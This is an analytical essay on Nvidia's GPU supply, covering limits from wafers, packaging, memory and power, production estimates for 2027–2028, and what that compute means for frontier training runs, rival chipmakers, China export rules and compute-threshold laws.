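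Evidence from actual use favors the longer schedules, because buyers keep running an old architecture long after they stop ordering it. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, customers were fully using their Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, even though the oldest Ampere chips were more than five years old. Hopper sales had fallen to about $2 billion in its thirteenth quarter, a small fraction of Nvidia's revenue.

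Recent rental prices also suggest that Nvidia's GPUs are not losing their value quickly. On the November 2026 call, Nvidia said that some customers had renewed multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price, and that the B300's rental price had risen more than 60% since launch, according to 东方财富网.

These figures come from the seller, though, and "up to twice" describes the best contract, not the average. The rise also followed a steep fall. Renting an H100, the main Hopper GPU, cost about $4 an hour or more in 2023 and closer to $2 in 2025. Since the chip didn't change, supply and demand seem to have affected its price more than age did. Prices could fall again if GPU production catches up with demand, and most Hoppers have not yet reached the end of a six-year schedule.

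Electricity costs too little to make owners retire an old GPU on its own. An H100 and its share of the data center's equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, the price could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, though staff, repairs and the building add to the cost.

A shortage of power strengthens the case for replacing older chips. At 8-bit precision, an H100 delivers about 2 dense petaflops, or 1.4 petaflops per kilowatt. Rubin delivers about 17.5, or 7 per kilowatt. An operator limited to 100 megawatts could therefore get about five times as much computing by replacing H100s with Rubins, and could earn much more from the same power.

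How long GPUs stay in use therefore depends mainly on whether chips or power is scarcer. While chips are scarcer, an operator with a new Rubin rack does best to put it in a new building and keep the Hoppers running in the old one. Once sites with power become harder to get than GPUs, operators have to remove old machines to make room for new ones, and each improvement in performance per watt gives them more reason to do so.

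Nvidia expects its largest sites to replace their GPUs, though not every year. StatementDog's transcript describes a 4.25-gigawatt campus in Portsmouth that OpenAI will use. The campus has room for about 1.5 million GPUs per generation and could be upgraded several times in 20 years. If upgrades came every five or six years, it would house three or four sets of GPUs in that time, while Nvidia would release about ten architectures at its current pace.

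## How many of these systems can be made and powered

A working GPU needs compute dies, a package, memory, a place in a finished rack and a building with electricity. The scarcest of these limits how many GPUs can be put to work. If suppliers made enough dies for 10 million GPUs in a year but enough memory for only 6 million, Nvidia could ship only 6 million, and the remaining dies would go unused until more memory was available.

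In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that its customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in the next fiscal year, but that it had supply for only about 70%. According to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

### What Nvidia expects to sell

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centers. It forecasts a 12% rise to $130 billion in the following quarter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* notes that the following quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

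In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%, partly because it had secured more supply. The forecast assumes no sales of data center processors to China.

| Fiscal year | Approximate calendar year | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2025 | $216 billion |
| 2027 | 2026 | about $424 billion, including the forecast for the last quarter |
| 2028 | 2027 | about $741 billion, at 75% growth |

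The first figure comes from Nvidia's annual results. If customers' August forecasts still hold, customers would want to buy about $847 billion of Nvidia's products in fiscal 2028, about $106 billion more than it could supply.

The three years add up to $1.38 trillion. In March 2026 Huang forecast at least $1 trillion over the same period, but that figure covered only the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Data centers provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so the total comparable to his forecast is now nearly $1.3 trillion.

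The forecast covers Blackwell, Rubin and Rubin Ultra. It doesn't include Feynman, because fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, months before Feynman is likely to ship.

### What the $390 billion covers

secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and reserve factory capacity, rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. Nvidia's other commitments include renting cloud services, leasing data centers and investing in other companies. Shilov puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, so the $390 billion appears to cover only supply.

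NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* breaks down the July figure by year:

| Fiscal year | Supply and capacity commitments, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 and later | $6 billion |

Kerravala reports that Kress said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. As of July, however, 96% of the money committed under them was due by January 2029. The $111 billion Nvidia has added since may be due on a different schedule. Nvidia has postponed its full report for the October quarter (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*).

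As of July, Nvidia had committed to $87 billion of purchases for fiscal 2028, which would cover about 43% of the roughly $204 billion its products would cost that year. That estimate is based on Nvidia's forecast that it will keep 72–73% of revenue as gross profit.

A larger commitment also doesn't guarantee more parts. Most of the July increase was for memory, and Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) gives the same explanation for the October increase. Memory prices were rising, so some of the extra money probably pays for higher prices rather than more chips.

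### Wafers

TSMC has no close competitor in making dies for Rubin GPUs. About 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. In November 2025, Taiwanese newspapers reported that TSMC would increase its 3-nanometre capacity from 100,000–110,000 wafers a month to about 160,000, and that Nvidia would get up to 35,000 of those wafers a month.

At 35,000 wafers a month, Nvidia would receive about 25 million dies a year, or 19 million if three quarters of them are usable. Each pair of Rubin GPUs needs five large dies, four for GPU compute and one for a Vera CPU, so the wafers would be enough for about 7.6 million GPUs a year.

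TSMC can't increase its output quickly. In January 2026 it planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, but chief executive C. C. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected the spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with most of the benefit in 2028 and 2029. Most of the wafers for Feynman's first year will therefore have to come from factories that TSMC was already building or planning in early 2026.

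Feynman is expected to use the A16 process. Phone and PC chips use processes from the same family, so Nvidia may have to compete with the makers of those chips for manufacturing capacity. Stacking could make getting enough capacity harder, since each GPU would need more silicon.

### Packaging

TSMC also owns most of the packaging capacity. Analysts estimated that it could process 75,000–80,000 CoWoS wafers (the wafers that become interposers) a month at the end of 2025, and expected 115,000–130,000 by the end of 2026. In July 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would use 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, about 60% of the world's supply.

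The number of GPUs per wafer depends on the size of the package. A Rubin package probably needs an interposer of between 4 and 5.5 reticles, judging by the area of its dies and memory stacks. A wafer can fit twelve square interposers of 4 reticles each, but only nine of 5.5 reticles.

At 120,000 wafers a month, TSMC would process 1.44 million in 2027. If Nvidia got about half of those, or 700,000, and each wafer held ten packages, 95% of which worked, Nvidia could package about 6.7 million GPUs.

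Packaging lines take less time to build than wafer factories, because they use simpler equipment and TSMC can install them in existing buildings. In November, Nvidia also announced plans to expand production with the packaging firms Amkor and Siliconware, and with Ibiden, Unimicron and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which make the substrates under the interposers. Insider also reports an agreement with the substrate maker Kinsus.

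Only three of the 14-reticle packages planned for 2028 fit on a wafer, so a Feynman GPU of that size would use three to four times as much interposer wafer area as a Rubin GPU. But it would also have room for about five times as many large compute dies, so Nvidia could ship fewer GPUs and still deliver more computing power.

### Memory

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. In May 2025 the research firm TrendForce forecast that they would ship more than 30 billion gigabits, or 3.75 billion gigabytes, in 2026. If Nvidia bought 60% of that, it would have enough for 7.8 million Rubin GPUs with 288 GB each.

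This number depends heavily on how much memory each GPU has. The same supply would be enough for 5.9 million GPUs with 384 GB each or 8.8 million with 256 GB. That may help explain reports that Nvidia is considering shorter memory stacks for Rubin Ultra. If memory is the scarcest part, putting less of it in each package lets Nvidia sell more GPUs.

HBM also competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in PCs and servers. Nvidia also needs ordinary memory for its Vera CPUs, up to 750 GB for each Rubin GPU.

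New memory factories will start to ease the shortage in 2027. SK Hynix planned to open the first part of its Yongin site in early 2027, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to start production at its fifth Pyeongtaek factory in 2028. A factory usually needs several quarters after opening to reach full output, so the shortage is unlikely to end before 2028.

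Nvidia expects the same. In August Kress described memory prices as "extreme" and said they would go "even higher into next year". CIO Dive reported that memory would remain the bottleneck until the end of fiscal 2028, although Kress had used the word "bottleneck" for supply in general. When an analyst asked which shortage was worst, Huang didn't rank them and said the entire supply chain was "running flat out".

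### Optical parts and racks

Rubin racks use copper for NVLink, so optical parts probably won't limit the number of GPUs in 2027. The racks still need optical links for the scale-out network. The lasers for these links come from a few companies, including Lumentum and Coherent, and laser makers were already short of capacity in 2025. In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent and to buy more of their products.

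Optical NVLink would need far more parts, about 18 optical engines per GPU in the NVL576 layout worked out earlier. If production of these engines falls short in 2028, Nvidia can use copper and sell the same GPUs in smaller NVLink domains.

Racks look less scarce than chips. If Nvidia sold 6.7 million GPUs a year, all in NVL72 racks, its manufacturing partners would have to build about 1,800 racks a week. Foxconn, the largest of them, said in November 2025 that it could make 1,000 AI racks a week and would reach 2,000 by the end of 2026. Not all of these are for Nvidia GPUs, but Quanta and Wistron also build NVL72 racks.

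Assembly requires a lot of electricity because manufacturers have to test each rack under load. If 1,800 racks a week each ran for two days at 180 kilowatts, the factories would need about 90 megawatts for testing alone. Companies can add assembly lines in about a year if the new rack is similar to the last one, but a change to Kyber would slow them down.

### Buildings with power

6.7 million GPUs drawing 2.5 kilowatts each need about 17 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that the world's data centers used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. It expected their use to reach 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, which means average demand would grow by about 10 gigawatts a year. Even if the new GPUs ran at three quarters of full power, those Nvidia produced in one year would need more than that.

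Nvidia's customers are already adding capacity at a similar rate. The smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI expect to have 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier, according to FactSet. These companies account for less than half of Nvidia's data center sales.

No single company controls this limit. Utilities decide when a site gets its grid connection, local authorities issue permits, and builders compete for electricians and transformers. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing their own gas turbines, but these are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of the three main suppliers, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines at the end of 2025. It planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026 and 24 from 2028. Most of these turbines will go to power companies.

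Huang still puts the wait for a site at two to three years, so Nvidia has begun helping customers secure land, power and buildings. At the Portsmouth campus in Ohio, it has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments. Nvidia expects the first buildings there to be ready in fiscal 2029, which could be in time for early Feynman systems.

Money is less of a constraint for the largest buyers. Nvidia expects the five biggest cloud companies to invest $1.3 trillion in 2027. Huang estimated the full cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, so $1.3 trillion would pay for about 22 gigawatts if the companies spent it all on Nvidia-based sites. But they also buy and design other chips, and some projects will not find a site on time.

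### Why revenue is a poor measure of computing power

Nvidia did not disclose how many Vera Rubin systems it shipped or their average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). GPU prices change too much for Nvidia's revenue to measure computing power, though readers tend to use it that way because these figures are missing.

Nvidia says it earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell and $40 billion from Vera Rubin. A Blackwell NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts per GPU with a fifth added for the rest of the site. The revenue per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and network, is then:

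- Blackwell: $25 billion ÷ 500,000 GPUs = $50,000
- Rubin: $40 billion ÷ 400,000 GPUs = $100,000

The price doubles, while dense 4-bit performance rises from 15 petaflops in a B300 to 35 in Rubin, so a customer gets only 17% more arithmetic per dollar. Part of the price increase pays for products that earlier figures did not include, such as LPUs, so a buyer who doesn't need them gets a larger improvement.

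Rising memory prices can increase revenue without adding any computing power. A Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM and 750 GB of ordinary memory has 1,038 GB in total. If memory prices rose by $10 per gigabyte, the GPU would cost Nvidia about $10,400 more to make. Passing on only that cost would raise a $100,000 price by 10%. To keep a 72% gross margin, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $37,000.

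Nvidia's forecasts imply that its product costs will rise 27% in the January quarter, from $29 billion to $37 billion, while revenue rises 12%. Part of the cost increase comes from the switch from Blackwell to the more expensive Rubin. Nvidia has already arranged price increases that take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, so part of that year's 75% growth will come from higher prices.

Wafer prices have a similar effect. If TSMC charged more per wafer and Nvidia passed the cost on, both companies would report growth even if the number of dies stayed the same.

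### An estimate for 2027

The figures above suggest how many Rubin GPUs each limit would allow in a year:

| Limit | Main assumption | GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 700,000 interposer wafers | 6.7 million |
| Racks | 2,000 a week, Foxconn's target | 7.5 million |
| Wafers | 35,000 a month | 7.6 million |
| HBM | 60% of the supply forecast for 2026 | 7.8 million |
| Powered sites | 20 gigawatts | 8 million |

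The 20-gigawatt figure comes from customers' forecasts, which implied that Nvidia's data center revenue would double in fiscal 2028. That would bring it to about $785 billion, equivalent to sales of 20 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems.

The order of the rows means little, because the inputs are rough and some are a year or more old. The HBM forecast, for example, predates the worst of the memory shortage. The limits are close together, which is more interesting than their order. Huang told investors that Nvidia had given all its suppliers the same numbers for 2027. A supplier that expanded far beyond the others would waste money, so they all tend to expand to about the same level. Relieving one shortage would therefore soon expose another.

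The next table estimates GPU production from packaging, then shows whether there is enough power to run the GPUs. For simplicity, it assumes that every GPU made in 2027 is either a Rubin or a two-die Rubin Ultra, and that both run at the same speed. One zettaflop is a million petaflops.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer wafers for Nvidia | 600,000 | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| Packages per wafer | 9 | 10 | 11 |
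| Share of packages that work | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| **GPUs made** | **4.9 million** | **6.7 million** | **8.4 million** |
| Power needed, at 2.5 kW per GPU | 12 GW | 17 GW | 21 GW |
| Power ready in time | 10 GW | 20 GW | 22 GW |
| **GPUs running** | **4 million** | **6.7 million** | **8.4 million** |
| Dense 4-bit performance, at 35 petaflops per GPU | 140 zettaflops | 233 zettaflops | 293 zettaflops |
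| Revenue per GPU made, if data center sales are $690 billion | $142,000 | $104,000 | $83,000 |

In the middle case, one year's GPUs would have as much computing power as about 58 million H100s at 8-bit precision.

Nvidia's expected growth implies data center sales of about $690 billion in fiscal 2028. As the last row shows, all three cases fit that figure at different prices per GPU, so the revenue forecast alone can't identify the most likely case. Nvidia estimates that 1.5 million GPUs at Portsmouth would bring in $150–200 billion, or $100,000–133,000 each, which favors the lower two cases. The high case would need either a lower price per GPU or more revenue than Nvidia expects.

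The estimate depends most on how many sites have power on time. If only half of the 20 gigawatts were ready, the middle case would fall from 6.7 million running GPUs to 4 million. By comparison, changing the number of interposer wafers by 100,000 changes production by about a million GPUs, and one package more or less per wafer changes it by about 700,000. Power is also the hardest input to check, because no one publishes a reliable count of sites that will open on schedule. A late site only delays the use of its GPUs, though, since the owner can store them or Nvidia can send them to another customer.

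Two other assumptions could lower the result. If a quarter of the GPUs were still B300s, average performance would fall 14%, to 30 petaflops. Nvidia's figures for Portsmouth imply 2.8 kilowatts per GPU instead of 2.5. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would run about 7.1 million GPUs, which is still enough for the middle case but leaves little margin.

Whether Rubin Ultra has two or four dies per package hardly affects the total computing power, because a four-die package would be twice as fast but use about twice as much of an interposer wafer.

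### Will growth stop in 2028?

The bank Nomura reportedly forecast in November 2026 that the number of AI servers would grow by 54% in 2027 and by only 3% in 2028. It expected revenue from them to grow by 143% in 2027. These figures imply that the average server will cost 58% more in 2027, which is close to the 60% increase in Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt from Blackwell to Vera Rubin.

The 54% is harder to reconcile with the estimate above. Suppose Rubin brings in $50 billion in the January quarter, after $20 billion in October's, and Blackwell provides the rest of fiscal 2027's data center revenue. At $50,000 per Blackwell GPU and $100,000 per Rubin, the middle case compares with fiscal 2027 as follows:

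| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, middle case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue | $393 billion | $690 billion | +76% |
| GPUs | 7.2 million | 6.7 million | −7% |
| Power | 15 GW | 17 GW | +13% |
| Dense 4-bit performance | 121 zettaflops | 233 zettaflops | +92% |

On these numbers, Nvidia would sell slightly fewer GPUs in fiscal 2028 than the year before, yet nearly twice as much computing power. Nomura's forecast covers the whole market, so faster growth in other companies' chips could explain part of the difference. Rubin GPUs could also cost less than $100,000 each, in which case Nvidia would sell more of them.

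The 3% forecast for 2028 depends heavily on what counts as a server. If each rack counts as one server and customers switch from Oberon to the larger Kyber, the number of servers could stay flat while the number of GPUs rises.

TSMC was more optimistic. In January 2026 it expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by an average of 55–60% a year from 2024 to 2029. That is a forecast of revenue, so it includes higher prices and more silicon per GPU, but it leaves little room for a year without growth. Here is what the two forecasts would mean for Nvidia if the number of GPUs followed them from the middle case, still at Rubin's speed:

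| | GPUs in 2028 | Dense 4-bit performance | New power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% growth | 6.8 million | 240 zettaflops | 17 GW |
| 55% growth | 10.3 million | 361 zettaflops | 26 GW |

Feynman would add little to either row. If a tenth of the GPUs in 2028 were Feynman GPUs, each twice as fast as a Rubin, total performance would rise by 10%.

Growth of 20–30% in the number of GPUs looks more likely than 3% or 55%. TSMC's recent investments should start to produce wafers in quantity in 2028, and several new memory factories will be running by then, so 3% seems too low unless demand weakens or many sites open late. But 55% would require 26 gigawatts of new power in one year for Nvidia's GPUs alone. Huang estimates that each site takes two to three years, so developers would already need to have secured most of the land and power. At 25% growth, Nvidia would make about 8.3 million GPUs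 in 2028, which would need 21 gigawatts.

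## What the plan means for frontier AI developers

AI developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. California's AI safety law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, which makes that number a convenient unit for estimating how many such models Nvidia's racks could train.

### From racks to training runs

A Rubin GPU delivers 17.5 petaflops in FP8, an 8-bit number format, so the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack deliver 1.26 exaflops, or roughly 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. Training reaches only part of this speed because GPUs are idle during repairs and while data arrives from memory or other GPUs. At 30% utilisation, one rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 useful operations per second and would take 8.8 years to reach 10^26 operations, while a hundred racks would take about 32 days.

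Those hundred racks hold 7,200 GPUs and draw 18 megawatts. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $1.1 billion. If it lasts five years, 32 days of use account for $19 million of that cost, and electricity adds about $1 million. A run of 10^26 operations therefore costs around $20 million, not counting salaries, interest and failed attempts.

| Rack | FP8 exaflops | Time for 10^26, one rack | Time for 10^26, 100 racks |
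|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1.2 | 8.8 years | 32 days |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72, two-die packages | about 1.2 | 8.8 years | 32 days |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, two-die packages | about 2.4 | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 as announced | about 4.8 | 2.2 years | 8 days |
| Feynman NVL72 (scenario) | 2.4 | 4.4 years | 16 days |
| Feynman NVL144 (scenario) | 4.8 | 2.2 years | 8 days |

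The Feynman rows are a scenario that assumes each package is twice as fast as Rubin. The second row matters most for planning because, if the reports about two-die packages and the Kyber delay are right, a developer who receives 100 Rubin Ultra racks in 2027 can train no faster than with 100 of today's racks.

The choice of number format matters more than any of these upgrades. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, the 16-bit format that developers have long used for training. On older chips the ratio was about 2. A training run that would take a hundred Vera Rubin racks 141 days in BF16 would take 16 days if the developer could do all of it in NVFP4.

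The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record kept growing at that rate from mid-2025, it would reach 6 × 10^28 operations in mid-2028. A run of that size would take 10,000 Vera Rubin racks about 200 days. At the production rate estimated above for 2027, Nvidia would make that many racks in less than six weeks, so its output is unlikely to limit the size of a single run, though the need for 1.8 gigawatts of power might.

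### Where developers' computing power goes

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

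The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. But Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the mid-sized Opus 4 models, a figure that now looks at least three times too high. Other outside estimates of secret training runs may be just as far off, including some of those behind the fivefold trend.

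A run of this size uses very little of a large developer's hardware. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how it calculates them from chip specifications and power capacity. One H100 delivers 1,979 teraflops in FP8, so a Vera Rubin rack is equivalent to roughly 600 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had at the end of 2025. The last column shows how many runs of 10^26 each developer could do in a year if it did nothing else, again at 30% utilisation.

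| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Runs of 10^26 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 327 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 297 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 223 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 187 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 115 |

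So one such run would take less than half a percent of Anthropic's yearly capacity. Serving customers takes a large part of the rest. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training that year and about $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

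Reinforcement learning also takes up a larger share of training than before. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, compared with 149 for o3.

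In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, so the speed of a training run depends partly on decode. Memory bandwidth, NVLink and fast CPUs therefore matter for training too, and petaflops don't measure their effect. Most developers will use the hardware on Nvidia's roadmap to run more experiments, do more reinforcement learning and serve more users before they use it for a much larger pretraining run.

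### How fast capacity is growing

By the end of 2025, companies worldwide had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were probably running. The five developers in the table used the equivalent of 6.1 million, or 38% of the running capacity. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, open models and other uses.

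Epoch AI finds that growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) repeats an earlier figure of 3.3-fold a year, but that figure describes total capacity since 2022, so it includes the faster growth of 2023.

Individual sites are growing faster still. The computing capacity of the largest data center is doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's data. In June 2026, Epoch projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028. At 30% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in under two days and Hyperion in about 13 hours.

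The estimates for Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028 fall below the 2.5-fold annual trend. Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so the trend implies 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028. The estimate above of 6.7 million Rubin-class GPUs in 2027 equals about 58 million H100s. For 2028, 8.3 million GPUs, a tenth of them Feynmans at twice Rubin's speed, would equal about 80 million.

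| Year | New capacity on trend (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's estimated share | Left for other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 83 million | 58 million (70%) | 25 million |
| 2028 | 208 million | 80 million (38%) | 128 million |

The 2027 row is plausible, since Nvidia already supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power. But for the trend to hold in 2028, Nvidia's competitors would have to sell five times as much as in 2027. If their sales grow only as fast as Nvidia's, the world adds about 114 million in 2028, and total capacity rises 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

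Petaflops may understate the growth that users notice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, which Nvidia and its competitors have been improving.

### Chips from other companies

Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips that don't come from Nvidia. The chip company Broadcom helps design and supply Google's, which are called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice what it shipped the previous quarter.

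Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October come to roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, using the prices per GPU estimated above and counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. By that estimate, TPUs made up about a quarter of the two companies' combined output, a much larger share than revenue suggests. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third quarter, less than a sixth of Nvidia's data center revenue. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, talked about this business possibly doubling in 2027.

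Tan also said that the newest TPU, the 8i, matches or surpasses a Vera Rubin GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. This is a supplier's claim, and no published test supports it. But even a slower TPU can be the cheaper way for Google to train a model, because Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on every chip it designs itself.

Amazon's Trainium business depends heavily on one customer, Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using Trainium2 chips with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by March 2028.

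AMD's Helios rack holds 72 GPUs, the same number as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, and AMD promises slightly more FP8 performance, at 1.4 exaflops. OpenAI has started to receive its own chip, developed with Broadcom. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but Epoch AI says they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

SemiAnalysis argues that buyers benefit from having TPUs as an alternative to Nvidia's chips even before they use any, presumably because Nvidia then offers them better terms. The drawback of using several suppliers is that developers must adapt their software to each type of chip. Anthropic accepts this extra work and uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium.

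### The largest contracts

The largest AI developers have ordered computing power years ahead, much of it from Nvidia's competitors.

| Developer | Supplier and chips | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broadcom, OpenAI's own chip | 10 GW | Late 2026 to the end of 2029 |
| OpenAI | AMD GPUs | 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Oracle's cloud, mainly Nvidia GPUs | Reportedly $300 billion | About five years from 2027 |
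| Anthropic | Google TPUs, supplied by Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | Several GW, 1 GW of it in 2026 | Several years |
| Meta | AMD GPUs | 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 |

The figures for OpenAI and Meta come from announcements and press reports published between September 2025 and February 2026. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, which Anthropic called its biggest computing commitment yet. Google builds for itself, so it needs no such contract. Its Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027.

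Anthropic has also rented capacity from a competitor, SpaceXAI. It agreed to take all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

The four rows with a definite power figure and chips from suppliers other than Nvidia total 25.5 gigawatts, compared with about 17 gigawatts for all the GPUs Nvidia might make in 2027. The comparison favors the competitors, because their contracts run for several years and depend on milestones. The deployments also depend on financing. CRN reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. By early September they had closed the first $35 billion, for a one-gigawatt deployment by Anthropic.

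OpenAI's internal forecast is a useful check on the announcements. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, slightly more slowly than before.

### What China can buy

US export rules keep nearly everything on the roadmap out of China. The rules score a chip by multiplying its dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the number format. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licence applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

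| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth | Open to case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| B300 | 60,000 | 8 TB/s | No |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 19.2 TB/s | No |
| LP30 | about 9,800 | No HBM | Apparently |

Rubin's score is nearly seven times the limit, and Feynman's will almost certainly be higher. The LPU is an exception because it does little arithmetic per chip, and the rule's bandwidth limit applies to DRAM, which the LPU doesn't use for weights. By these two criteria, Nvidia could apply to sell China one of its fastest inference products. A licence would still come with conditions, and the Chinese government could discourage companies from buying.

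Chinese developers therefore depend on older Nvidia chips, GPUs they rent abroad and domestic processors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for mid-2026, Horinger has about 77,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 25 days. A gap that large limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve, but they could still train a model as large as most of the 2026 Claudes if they can match Anthropic's algorithms.

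### Laws with compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later stages such as reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

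Lawmakers chose to count operations because a developer can estimate them before training, when there is no model to test. They also assumed that a run of this size would be expensive and that a dangerous model would need one. Cheaper hardware weakens the assumption about expense. A single Vera Rubin rack, at about $7 million, could pass the EU threshold in under 11 months, and a hundred racks could do it in three days for about $2 million. The rules would then apply to many small companies whose models are far from the frontier. Lower-precision formats make passing the threshold cheaper still, because a 4-bit operation is cheaper than a 16-bit one but counts the same toward it.

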